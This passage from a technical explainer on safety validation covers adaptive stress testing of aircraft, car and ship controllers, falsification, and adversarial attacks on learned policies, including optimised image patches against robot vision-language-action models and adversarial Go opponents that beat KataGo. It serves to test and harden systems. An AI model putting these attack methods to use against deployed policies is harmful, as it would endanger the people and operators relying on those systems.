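The alternative is to compute the whole Pareto front. Ordinary backward induction stores one best value for each state and time. The tester can instead store a list of loss and log-likelihood pairs, dropping a pair only when another is at least as good in both. This finds every Pareto-optimal combination in a single pass, but the lists can become very long.

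An option that needs less computation is to replace the weighted sum with a rule that can select points inside the convex hull. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) uses *Chebyshev scalarisation* for this, together with an archive of the undominated solutions found so far. The Chebyshev rule measures how far a trajectory falls short of the best value on each objective, weights the shortfalls, and picks the trajectory whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. The failure with loss 40 falls short by 40 in loss and by 11.50 in log-likelihood. If a unit of log-likelihood counts 3.5 times as much as a unit of loss, the larger of its weighted shortfalls is 40.3. The rule picks this failure because the corresponding figures are 48.3 for loss 80, 50 for loss 30 and 80 for loss 0.

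However, the Chebyshev score isn't a sum over steps. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that ordinary dynamic programming's additivity assumption then fails, and the best next move can depend on the rewards collected so far. So the adversary again needs a larger state.

Weighted searches can still speed up exact searches. *Efficient Solution of Discrete Subproblems Arising in Integer Optimal Control* (2022) solves the weighted version first, as an ordinary shortest-path problem, and uses the resulting bounds to guide an exact search. According to *Solving the Constrained Random Disambiguation Path Problem via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2025), the search should not stop at the weighted stage, since the true optimum may not be among the paths visited in that stage.

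### Three ways to combine loss and likelihood

The weighted sum is one of three common objectives. Corso and colleagues also describe a piecewise cost. For a safe trajectory, it depends on how close the trajectory came to failing, and for a failing trajectory, it is minus the trajectory's probability. The search therefore moves toward failure first and, once it finds one, looks for more probable failures. The third objective is the hard constraint from the previous section, which rules out every safe trajectory.

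With an exact solver and a safety threshold of zero, the switching cost and the hard constraint give the same answer. In the example, both select the trajectory with loss 30, whatever the scale of the rewards. The two methods differ mainly when the solver is approximate, because it can learn from a near miss only under the switching cost. Stanford AI Lab calls the switching cost the ideal way to include probability but adds that a weighted penalty may be easier to optimise.

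The hard constraint's answer also has a cleaner interpretation. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, identify it as the mode, or highest point, of the failure distribution. The weighted adversary's answer is the mode of a different distribution, one proportional to P(τ) multiplied by exp(L(τ)/λ), which exaggerates the probability of harmful trajectories by an amount that depends on λ. (Averaging under the same exponential weighting leads to the entropic version of the trade-off, which belongs with errors in the model.)

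The hard constraint doesn't account for severity, but the tester can do so by changing the definition of failure. If failure requires a loss of at least 40, for instance, the missing trajectory becomes the most likely failure. Raising the required loss step by step traces the whole front, just as lowering the likelihood floor does, and standard tools for finding the most likely failure can do this without modification.

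Corso and colleagues' version of the weighted sum uses the probability itself, whereas the textbook uses its logarithm. In the example, their adversary picks loss 80 for any λ below about 81 and loss 0 for any λ above that, so it never picks the failure with loss 30. On a plain probability scale, 0.01 and 0.000001 are both close to zero, so the penalty barely distinguishes a fairly common failure from a very rare one. The logarithm therefore seems clearly preferable for rare failures.

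### How testers set the weight

Corso and colleagues leave λ to the user. In adaptive stress testing, which searches for the most likely failure, the comparable setting is the penalty for ending safely, and practitioners mostly make it so large that its exact value stops mattering. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) justifies this on the grounds that the search should find a failure before it starts to improve the likelihood. The penalty of 10⁴ from the previous section was for balancing a pole on a cart; Koren and colleagues list 10⁵ for a car at a pedestrian crossing and infinity for aircraft collision avoidance. When the step rewards are log-probabilities, a penalty of 10⁴ is effectively a hard constraint, because a failure can be 10⁴³⁴³ times less likely than a safe run and still score higher.

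Some testers do want severity to count. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, tested software that turns a flight plan into a predicted path. They scored each safe run as log p − d, where d is the miss distance, and multiplied the same quantity by 100 for a failure. One unit of d therefore counts as much as one unit of log-likelihood, so measuring d in kilometres instead of metres would change their relative weight a thousandfold. The factor of 100 multiplies both terms, so it leaves their relative weight unchanged among failures. It does change how a failure ranks against a safe run, and it raises the failure's score only when log p − d is positive. If log p − d is −5, a safe run scores −5 and a failure scores −500. Moss and colleagues caution that their reward may not suit other problems.

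A tester who needs a weighted sum can start from a concrete judgment, such as how much extra loss would justify looking at a trajectory ten times less likely. Dividing that amount by 2.30 gives λ. In the example, an extra loss of 10 gives λ ≈ 4.3, which selects the failure with loss 80, while an extra loss of 20 gives λ ≈ 8.7, which selects no failure. Reasonable people could choose either amount, so a single λ is hard to defend, and a sweep over λ is usually worth the extra computation.

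No value of λ turns the score into expected loss. At λ = 5 the adversary chooses a failure with loss 80 over one with loss 30, but the first contributes 10⁻⁶ × 80 = 0.00008 to the policy's expected loss and the second contributes 10⁻² × 30 = 0.3. Ranking failures by loss times probability is equivalent to ranking them by the *logarithm* of the loss plus the log-likelihood, whereas the score uses the loss itself.

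### What to report

Readers can interpret a weighted result only if the tester gives the trajectory's loss and log-likelihood separately, because a combined score of 2.37 could come from many different pairs. They also need the value of λ, the scale of the rewards, the base of the logarithm, the time step, the nominal model, the definition of failure and the solver's stopping rule. It also helps to report the range of λ over which the same trajectory ranks first, since this shows how much the result depends on the tester's choice of λ.

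A search that returns a safe trajectory should be reported with the same details, because an exact solver's failure to find a dangerous trajectory still limits how likely one can be. At λ = 7 the solver returns the safe trajectory, so every other trajectory's loss must be at most 7 times the amount by which its log-likelihood falls below the safe trajectory's. Any trajectory with a loss of 30 or more has a probability of at most 1.4 per cent, and any with a loss of 80 or more has a probability of at most about 1 in 93,000. These limits apply to each trajectory separately. A thousand trajectories with losses of 80 could all satisfy the second limit and still add up to a failure probability of 1 per cent.

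## How are likely failures found in systems too large to solve exactly?

Backward induction needs a list of states and a probability for every transition, and people testing real flight software usually have neither. Lee and colleagues tested a new aircraft collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration had supplied as a compiled program with hidden internal state. They could run the program, but they couldn't put it into a chosen state or find out which states might come next. *Adaptive stress testing* (AST) searches for the most likely failure under these conditions. Lee, Kochenderfer and three co-authors introduced it at a 2015 avionics conference, using the same aircraft problem, and the later study describes the method in full. Testers have since used it on cars, ships, commercial trucks and language models.

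### Three functions and a seed

The search program interacts with the simulator through three functions. The first resets the simulation to a fixed starting state. The second advances it by one time step and returns the likelihood of that step's disturbance, whether a failure occurred, and the miss distance. The third reports whether the run has ended, either in a failure or at the time limit.

In the simplest version, the adversary sets each disturbance directly, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's acceleration. Lee and colleagues instead have it choose a seed for the simulator's random number generator at each step. The simulator uses the seed to draw a disturbance from the nominal model and reports how likely that draw was. Because the same seed always produces the same draws, the adversary can go back to any earlier situation by resetting the simulator and replaying the seeds that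 led there, without seeing or saving the state. This also suits large simulators made of many modules, because setting one global seed is much easier than collecting every module's state.

A drawback of seeds is that neighbouring ones produce unrelated results. If seed 1,000 produces a promising manoeuvre, seed 1,001 won't produce a slightly sharper one, so the search can only draw more seeds and keep the good ones. The main aircraft test simulated 2,000 encounters of up to 50 steps from each start, or at most 100,000 steps, so a manoeuvre with a one-in-a-million chance per step would probably never occur. A search over seeds is therefore better at finding unlucky combinations of fairly ordinary events than at finding a single very unlikely event.

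### What a finite penalty still guarantees

When the penalty for a safe ending is only the miss distance, a likely safe run can outscore an unlikely failure, as with the three safety margins. But every failure receives the same bonus, so failures rank only by their log-likelihoods. Any failure an exact solver returns is therefore the most likely one, however small the penalty.

If the exact solver returns a safe run with score S, that score again limits how likely any failure can be. Every failure must satisfy log P ≤ S − B, where P is its probability and B is the failure bonus, because otherwise the solver would have returned that failure instead. With three safety margins, no bonus and the final margin as miss distance, the solver returned a safe run that scored −2.32, so no crash can have a probability above about 10 per cent. The most likely crash has a probability of 1 per cent, so the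 limit is correct but loose.

These guarantees require the distance hint to apply only at the end of safe runs. The general formulation by Koren and colleagues also allows an optional hint at every step, which affects the scores of failing runs and can change which failure ranks first. For example, an adversary rewarded for getting close to failure early may prefer a fast approach to a more probable slow one. The tester can rescore the failures afterwards by log-likelihood alone, but the search may already have missed the most likely one.

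The guarantees also hold only with an exact solver, which is not feasible for a large system. Koren and colleagues point out that the likelihood of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the likelihood of all the others, but they warn that AST can settle on a local optimum. The failure it finds then gives only a lower bound on the likelihood of the most likely failure. If AST finds a failure with a log-likelihood of −40, the most likely failure has a log-likelihood of at least −40, and it could be much higher.

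### Searching a tree of seeds

Lee and colleagues' solver is a form of *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method widely used in programs that play Go. Each node of the tree is a sequence of seeds, and each iteration simulates one complete encounter. From the root, the solver repeatedly picks the seed with the highest value of

Q + c √(log N / n)

Here Q is the average total reward of earlier runs through that seed, N is the number of visits to the node, and n is the number of times the solver has tried the seed there. The second term favours seeds with few trials, and c sets how strongly. When the solver reaches a sequence not yet in the tree, it adds a node and completes the encounter with random seeds, which amounts to ordinary simulation from the nominal model. Then it updates the averages along the path.

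There are so many seeds that an unmodified search would try a new one on every visit and never build on a good one. *Progressive widening* prevents this by limiting a node to about kNᵅ seeds after N visits. With Lee and colleagues' settings, k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, a node has about 25 seeds after 100 visits and 320 after 2,000, so the solver returns to each seed several times on average.

The average reward is an imperfect guide here, since the tester wants the single best run. A seed that leads to one collision and nine wide passes may have a worse average than one that leads to ten near misses. Lee and colleagues store the best run separately, because it often comes from a random completion that the tree doesn't record, but the averages still determine where the solver searches next. This kind of search converges to the optimum with unlimited iterations, but there is no guarantee of how close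 it gets with a fixed budget.

### Near collisions with a new avoidance system

The system under test was a prototype of ACAS X, which was meant to replace TCAS, the collision avoidance system on large airliners. ACAS X had already done better than TCAS in conventional simulation. In the largest comparison, with about 75 million encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 0.00036 with a later ACAS X version and 0.00044 with TCAS. The stress test was meant to find how the remaining failures happen.

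In the basic test, two aircraft carried ACAS X. A statistical model built from US radar data supplied the pilots' ordinary manoeuvres and realistic starting positions that were likely to lead to trouble. Each search kept its starting positions fixed. The sensors had no noise, and the pilots followed every advisory perfectly after a delay of five seconds, or three seconds for later advisories. The adversary could therefore affect only the flying that the advisories left to the pilots. It could not make an altimeter faulty or make a pilot ignore an advisory.

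The search found near mid-air collisions from 18 of 100 starts. Several resulted from bad timing. In one, the system ordered an aircraft to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot reacted. The pilot then began climbing from below the other aircraft, and the system reversed its order too late. Other cases involved very fast turns, pilots who manoeuvred against an advisory before complying, or an aircraft that suddenly climbed or dived toward another just before they passed. Lee and colleagues considered these sudden climbs and dives even rarer than their model implied, because real pilots receive an earlier traffic alert that the simulator left out.

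When three aircraft converged on one point, the search found near collisions from 25 of 100 starts, using half as many iterations. Some of these encounters exposed a fault in the system's logic. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, with one climbing and the other descending. If one of the three receives conflicting messages, it can stay level while the others go around it. In these encounters, all three received conflicting messages and the system gave them the same climb rate, so they closed in without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it for both ACAS X and TCAS. The search rediscovered it without access to the code, which is good evidence that AST can find real design faults.

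The 18 and 25 per cent measure how often the search succeeded, which is a poor guide to how often aircraft nearly collide. Lee and colleagues also ran ordinary random simulation for the same computing time on the same laptop. It found no near collisions from the 100 two-aircraft starts, while the tree search found more as its time increased. But random simulation is a weak baseline for events this rare. The flight management study by Moss and colleagues compared AST with both random simulation and the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly shifts its sampling toward failures. AST found more inconsistencies in the predicted flight paths than either method, and those it found were more likely.

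### Failures that only one system has

A new system can be safer overall than the old one and still fail in situations the old one would have handled. To find such cases, Lee and colleagues developed *differential* adaptive stress testing, which runs two simulators in parallel with the same seeds, one containing the system under test and the other a baseline. The adversary gains a bonus if the system under test fails and loses the same amount if the baseline fails. Its score also falls as the miss distance of the system under test grows, rises as the baseline's grows, and includes the log-likelihoods of both runs.

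They searched 2,700 starts in each direction and kept the ten best runs from each:

| System that fails | System that copes | Near collisions in 27,000 runs | Starts they came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X | TCAS | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS | ACAS X | 39 | 22 |

Lee and colleagues found it reassuring that TCAS had 39 per cent more failures, since this agrees with conventional simulation. TCAS also failed from more than twice as many starting situations, which is probably the fairer comparison because the ten best runs from one start may be nearly identical. Neither count estimates how much riskier one system is than the other.

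The individual cases were more useful to the designers. ACAS X tends to alert later than TCAS, which avoids needless alerts but leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. In one encounter, an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. TCAS resolved the conflict by alerting both aircraft earlier, but ACAS X failed to resolve it. TCAS sometimes reversed its advisories at the wrong moment. In one case, the pilots responded late and kept following advisories that no longer fitted the situation, and the aircraft crossed in altitude three times before nearly colliding.

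Unlike the single-system score, the differential score doesn't rank failures by likelihood alone, because it also rewards the baseline's miss distance. If the tester measures distance in feet, an extra 100 feet of clearance for the baseline makes up for a drop of 100 in the combined log-likelihood. A constant bonus for any safe baseline run would avoid this problem but give the search less guidance.

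The shared seeds guarantee the same disturbances only while the two systems behave alike. Once their advisories differ, the aircraft are in different states, and the same seed can produce different manoeuvres. Part of the difference in outcome may then come from how the pilots happened to fly.

### Continuous noise at a pedestrian crossing

*Deep reinforcement learning* trains a neural network to choose disturbances by trial and error. Its main attraction is that when a disturbance consists of continuous numbers, the network can set them directly and adjust them gradually, which a search over seeds can't do.

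Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, tested a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. At each of up to 50 steps, the adversary set the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's readings of the pedestrian's position and velocity, each in two directions. Each step's Mahalanobis distance, which puts metres and metres per second on a common scale and accounts for correlations, reduced the reward. Because the distances are not squared, the collision with the smallest total distance is not necessarily the most probable one.

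Their earlier network needed the simulator's hidden state and a separate training run for every start. They replaced it with a *recurrent* network, which has a memory and takes only the previous disturbance as input. Adding the start as a second input let one network cover a continuous range of starts. To compare solvers, they divided that range into 32 regions:

| Solver | Regions with a collision | Average total distance | Smallest total distance |
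|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 21 | 192.9 | 145.8 |
| Earlier network, one per start | 29 | 229.8 | 139.4 |
| Recurrent network, one per start | 30 | 236.3 | 125.5 |
| One recurrent network, tested at the same starts | 25 | 148.5 | 98.9 |
| One recurrent network, tested throughout each region | 32 | 133.9 | 91.7 |

The first four rows use the same 32 starts, the same car and the same reward, but the solvers gave different answers for the most likely collision. The one tree search found had a total distance nearly 50% larger than the best found from those starts. At most one of the four answers can be right, and none has been proven right.

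The ranking also depends on whether the tester prefers smaller distances or failures from more starts. The single recurrent network found the smallest distances but found no failure from 7 of the 32 starts, while the separately trained recurrent networks missed only 2. Tree search has a better average distance than the separate networks, but if the averages cover only successful searches, that may be because it missed the harder starts.

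Tuning also affects which failures the search finds. Koren and Kochenderfer trained the new networks with a discount factor of 0.99, so a disturbance at step 50 was penalised only about 61 per cent as much as the same disturbance at step 1. This favours collisions that depend on late disturbances.

A random draw from a six-dimensional normal distribution lies on average 2.35 from the mean, so 50 steps of ordinary noise add up to about 118. The best collision has a lower total, 91.7. The comparison is rough because a collision ends the run early, but it suggests that the car could fail without unusually large disturbances if they combined badly.

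### When there is no distance to follow

For some failures, no useful measure shows how close the system is to failing. The adversary then learns nothing about failure until it causes one, and the rest of its reward can steer it away from failures. A mature system fails only after improbable disturbances, but the adversary is penalized for choosing them, so it learns to choose likely ones instead.

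*Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) uses the Go-Explore algorithm to search for failures. Go-Explore had set records on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game where the player must complete many steps before scoring. The algorithm stores intermediate points, returns to one of them by replaying the moves that led there, and explores further from it. It favours points that look valuable and points it has rarely tried.

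In the driving version, each stored point represents a time step and a rounded disturbance. The algorithm also saves the full list of disturbances that led to that point, so the simulator can remain a black box. But two runs with different histories share a stored point whenever their latest disturbances round to the same value at the same step. The algorithm keeps only one of those histories, and it could discard the one that would have led to a collision.

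Koren and Kochenderfer tried three versions of the crossing. The two harder ones had no distance hint and required unlikely disturbances, and the hardest also split the same five seconds into 100 steps instead of 50. Go-Explore found failures in scenarios where tree search and deep reinforcement learning found none. In the easy version, the average disturbance at every step caused a collision, so the best possible total distance from the average was zero. That version is a useful check on the solvers because any collision with a larger total can't be the best one. Testers rarely know the right answer in advance, so it seems worth including at least one case where they do.

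### From a rough failure to a better one

Tree search and Go-Explore are good at reaching a failure but less good at refining it. The *backward algorithm* starts from a recorded failure and trains a neural network on its last few steps, where a collision is already close. Once the network can cause a failure from there, training moves to an earlier point in the recording, and so on back to the start. The network tries random variations along the way, so it can find a better failure than the recorded one. In the Go-Explore experiments, it improved every failure the solvers had found.

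Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, used the same algorithm to save computing time. A detailed driving simulator models the sensors and runs the car's full software, which makes thousands of trial runs expensive. They first found a collision in a cheaper simulator and then used it as the recording for the detailed one. The table gives the number of simulation steps until the first failure:

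| What the cheap simulator simplified | Cheap steps | Detailed steps, direct search | Detailed steps, backward algorithm | Same, reusing the cheap simulator's network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of 0.5 seconds instead of 0.1 | 25,600 | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 |
| All values rounded to one decimal place | 57,200 | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 |
| No filter to smooth the sensor readings | 112,000 | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 |

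In the last case, 112,000 fast steps saved about 42,000 detailed ones. The method therefore saves time only if a detailed step takes at least 2.7 times as long as a fast one, which is probably true of most industrial simulators. The table gives a single figure for each method, so it doesn't show how much the savings vary between training runs.

Some collisions in a low-fidelity simulator are artefacts of its simplifications. Koren and colleagues discard a recording if training moves back five times in a row without producing a failure in the detailed simulator. This usually happens early, when the runs are still short, so it wastes little computation. However, the rule could reject a real failure that was hard to reproduce. The method may also miss failures that arise only in the detailed simulator, for instance in perception software that the low-fidelity one leaves out, because the tester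 has no similar recording.

### When the search finds nothing

Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, applied AST to a ship's collision avoidance system. The adversary steered two other ships by adding up to five waypoints to each one's route. The system under test was a simple demonstrator with the known weakness that it could respond to only one ship at a time.

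The reward in the ship study departs further from likelihood than those in the aircraft and car studies. It uses a score for smooth changes of course instead of a probability model of ship traffic, and it also rewards steering toward an interception at each decision. The collisions the search finds may look plausible, but it doesn't identify the most likely one, so the method is closer to falsification with a preference for smooth routes.

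Sitorus and colleagues trained each of three solvers five times and counted how many of 100 traffic situations ended in a collision. Most training runs took more than five days on 64 processor cores. A recurrent network caused collisions in 66.8 situations on average, and the same training method without memory caused them in 65.2. That difference could easily be chance, because scores for the memoryless version ranged from 58 to 71. The third solver, soft actor-critic, averaged only 51.8, but in one situation it found a collision that the other two missed by making a much sharper turn than they did.

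No solver found a collision in two of the situations that Sitorus and colleagues examined closely. They explain that the other ships were too slow, too far away or on the wrong routes to intercept. That may well be right, but the explanation rests on the geometry of each encounter, and the failed searches don't prove it. In the aircraft study, Lee and colleagues found no near collision from 82 of the 100 two-aircraft starting conditions, and they say that either none was reachable or the algorithm failed to find one.

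An unsuccessful search for failures can be misleading. In a further experiment, Sitorus and colleagues changed the avoidance system to turn to port instead of starboard. The system could still respond to only one ship at a time, but the rate at which the trained adversary caused collisions fell from 68 to 19 per cent. After further training on both versions, the adversary reached 55 per cent. Testing with only the original adversary would have made the new version look far safer, when much of the apparent improvement arose because that adversary had adapted to the old version.

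A heuristic search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists. To judge how much evidence such a result provides, a tester can plant known faults in the system and count how many the same search finds with the same budget. If it finds 19 out of 20, then finding nothing in the original system is some evidence against faults of that kind, but not against kinds of faults that nobody thought to plant.

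## What does a search for the worst case alone show?

Planted faults give a tester some idea of how thorough a heuristic search is. An exhaustive search doesn't need this check. If it covers every disturbance in the allowed set and none violates the requirement, this proves that the requirement holds for that set, and the tester doesn't have to decide how probable any disturbance is. Corso and colleagues reserve this kind of proof for formal verification, which works on a mathematical model of the system. A black-box search might need a prohibitively large or even infinite number of runs to prove the same thing.

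A worst-case search needs no probabilities, which is also an advantage when someone chooses the disturbances on purpose. Once people learn that an attack works, its past frequency is a poor predictor of its future frequency.

### How close did the run come?

On large systems, worst-case search usually takes the form of falsification, and it needs a score that improves as a run gets closer to failure. A requirement written in temporal logic supplies one. Corso and colleagues write the near-collision rule from the first section as

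□ ¬(d_h < 500 ∧ d_v < 100)

where □ means "at all times" and d_h and d_v are the horizontal and vertical separations in feet. The *robustness* of a run is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it, and its size is the margin. At each moment, the tester takes the larger of d_h − 500 and d_v − 100, because either separation is enough on its own. The robustness is the smallest of these values over the whole run, because the rule must hold at every moment.

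| Second | d_h | d_v | d_h − 500 | d_v − 100 | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 300 | 1,500 | 200 | 1,500 |
| 1 | 1,200 | 220 | 700 | 120 | 700 |
| 2 | 400 | 140 | −100 | 40 | **40** |
| 3 | 400 | 160 | −100 | 60 | 60 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 210 | 700 | 110 | 700 |

This run is safe by 40 feet. If the adversary finds a disturbance that reduces the vertical separation at second 2 to 90 feet, the robustness becomes −10 and the search has found a violation.

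The score can be hard to optimise. Here it depends only on the vertical separation at second 2, so a small change anywhere else does not affect it. Corso and colleagues also warn that variables with large values can dominate. Suppose one pair of aircraft passes at the same altitude, 700 feet apart, and another passes with one aircraft 150 feet directly above the other. Their scores are 200 and 50, so the second pair seems closer to failure. If the tester divides each margin by its threshold, the scores become 0.4 and 0.5 and the order reverses. Some methods smooth the score and others score each variable separately, but the tester still has to decide how many feet of horizontal separation should count the same as one foot of vertical separation.

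### False observations within a bound

In the textbook's adversarial MDP, the adversary sets the next state. Much of the research on neural-network policies gives it control only over what the policy observes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, define a set B(s) of false observations that the adversary may substitute for the true state s. For a policy that picks a single action, the worst expected return satisfies

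V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ T(s′ | s, π(ŝ)) [ R(s, π(ŝ), s′) + γV(s′) ]

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and γ is the discount factor. The false observation ŝ affects only the action, and everything else depends on the true state. As in the textbook's version, π is fixed, so finding the adversary's best strategy is again an MDP. Zhang and colleagues show that applying the equation repeatedly converges to the exact answer.

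This adversary is less powerful than the textbook's because chance still decides what happens after each action. A false reading that raises the probability of a crash from 1 to 3 per cent counts as a loss of 2 per cent of the crash penalty. The analysis is therefore worst-case for the sensor only, and it still needs a probability model for the aircraft's motion. (Choosing the transition probabilities themselves is a different problem, which concerns errors in the model.)

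*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses a small grid world to show how much harm small observation errors can do. The policy is optimal when its observations are correct, and it is a lookup table, so its failures don't come from a neural network. An adversary that reports a cell next to the true one can keep the agent from its target and repeatedly send it into a trap.

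The 2020 paper also gives an upper limit on the damage that requires no search. If D is the greatest amount by which an allowed false observation can shift the policy's action probabilities, the expected return falls by at most αD, where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest reward in absolute value. This limit is usually very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is 19,802, but the return can't fall by more than 200, so the limit adds information only if D is below about 1 per cent. For a policy that picks a single action, D is either 0 or 1, so the limit helps only if no allowed false observation changes an action. Research on tighter guarantees continues, for example in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026).

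### The worst case that the search missed

Testers can't compute the worst-case adversary exactly when the observations are images, so they train one by trial and error. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained an adversary against simulated walking robots, treating the policy as a black box. Their adversary made the robots move backwards, whereas an earlier attack had left them standing almost still.

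For video games, this adversary would have to learn to produce whole images. In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) split the task in two. One part learns which action would hurt the policy most in the long run. The other uses the policy's network to calculate the small change to the image that pushes the policy toward that action. The learner then chooses among at most 18 actions instead of all possible images, and Sun and colleagues prove that the best strategy in this smaller MDP is still the best overall. But the tester needs access to the network's internals.

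Their results for Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, show how much the outcome depends on the search. Every method had the same bound of 0.0002 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1:

| How the image changes | Average score |
|---|---|
| No change | 21 |
| Random noise | 21 |
| Adversary trained to set the whole image | 20 |
| Largest shift in the policy's action probabilities | 15 |
| Push toward the action the policy rates lowest | 14 |
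| Push away from the policy's preferred action | −10 |
| The same push, with a better optimiser | −14 |
| Two-part adversary | −21 |

The adversary trained to set the whole image would find the worst case if training succeeded, but here it lowered the score by only a point. A tester who used it alone would have called the policy almost perfectly robust. Policies trained to resist attack can also look more robust than they are. In a task with a four-legged robot, one such policy earned 3,765 under the strongest earlier attack and 220 under the new one. The new attack wasn't always the strongest, though. On a task called HalfCheetah, it reduced the reward to −356, while the older one reduced it to −660. It makes sense to run several attacks and report the lowest result. *ARB4WM* (2026) also notes that apparent robustness can depend strongly on how the tester evaluates it.

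*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) compared 192 combinations of attack and defence on a lunar lander and a highway-driving simulation. Some common defences did more harm than the attacks, while averaging the last three observations worked consistently well. But the attacks calculate each change from the policy and the current observation, before the averaging. An adversary that planned ahead could push every observation in the same direction, and averaging would not remove that error.

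### Robots with cameras

The newest experiments concern *vision-language-action* policies, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) placed an optimised patch in the view of OpenVLA, an openly available policy, during a set of simulated household tasks. The attack succeeded in every trial with full access to the network and in 86 per cent of trials without it. The policy failed in 23.5 per cent of trials with no patch and 39.5 per cent with an ordinary one, so the presence of any patch adds 16 percentage points to the failure rate.

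Real robots are also vulnerable to adversarial attacks. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), adversarial patches reduced success from 72 to 12 per cent on one task and from 58 to 8 per cent on another, with 50 trials per condition. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), an adversarial object lowered the success rate by 14.3 to 18.6 per cent even when it was in view of only one of the robot's cameras. By contrast, mild image noise caused no observed loss of success in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026).

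These effects are large, but a comparison with undisturbed runs doesn't isolate the effect of optimisation. A long or large error might do the same damage without being optimised, and *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) points out that earlier studies of how robots recover from attacks lacked matched controls. The OpenVLA experiment did include such a control, an ordinary patch, which shows that most of the damage there came from optimisation. In the same experiment, the policy also failed in nearly a quarter of undisturbed runs, and a tester could find those failures by ordinary simulation.

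### A superhuman program loses to a weak opponent

In the board game Go, an adversary can do harm with legal moves, without false observations. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents against a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The opponents could query KataGo's network but couldn't read its weights.

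The first successful opponent exploited the scoring rules. It got KataGo to pass too early, then passed too, and won on points in 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it couldn't lose this way and trained a new opponent, which led KataGo into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones. The new opponent won all 1,048 games against the patched program without look-ahead. It also won 95.7 per cent of 1,052 games when the patched program examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72 per cent of games against the unpatched program when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

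These opponents lost to amateur Go players, and training them took less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. A generally stronger player would have beaten the amateurs too, so the opponents' success against KataGo suggests that it has a specific weakness.

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, a network from May 2023 beat the original adversary in 94.1 per cent of 2,000 games, even without look-ahead. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against this defence and two others:

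| Defence | New adversary's strategy | Positions the defender examines per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Offers two stones as bait | 512 | 91% |
| Same network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new adversaries | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
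| Same network | Long ring, many stones under threat | 512 | 81% |
| A different type of network, the vision transformer | Ring with several small groups inside | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did help. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the ring attack won only 27 per cent of games against the December 2023 network when KataGo examined 65,536 positions. The adversary that won 81 per cent of its games against the network with nine rounds of training won only 4 per cent when that network examined 4,096 positions per move.

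Another adversary beat the same network in 42 per cent of games at 65,536 positions, so a tester who had seen only the 4 per cent figure might have wrongly concluded that more look-ahead solved the problem. Three of the intermediate networks from the nine rounds also seemed hard to beat, but the final adversary defeated all of them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that these networks were no more robust than the last one and that their own adversaries had got stuck in training. Each win rate is therefore only a lower limit on what the best possible opponent could achieve.

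The Go results are probably the strongest argument for ignoring likelihood. A nominal model fitted to games between competent players would have given these odd strategies almost no probability, so a likelihood-weighted search would have avoided them. But the ring attack became more likely because people had discovered it. Human experts have learned to carry it out without a computer's help, and online players went on to find variants that KataGo's developer added to the training.

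### With no bound, everything fails

The rules of Go limit the adversary to legal moves, but many physical disturbances have no natural limit. A normal distribution gives every value a positive density, so if sensor errors are normally distributed, an adversary that may choose any possible error can make the instrument show anything. It could hide the intruder completely, and almost any collision avoidance policy would then fail. Zhang and colleagues (2020) say the problem can become trivial without bounds, and they suggest limits on sensor error as a natural choice for B(s).

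O'Kelly (2021) makes the same complaint about driving in *Accelerated Risk Assessment and Domain Adaptation for Autonomous Vehicles*. If the traffic model includes a driver on the wrong side of the road, the tester knows beforehand that the search will end in a collision, and finding that collision reveals almost nothing about the quality of the car.

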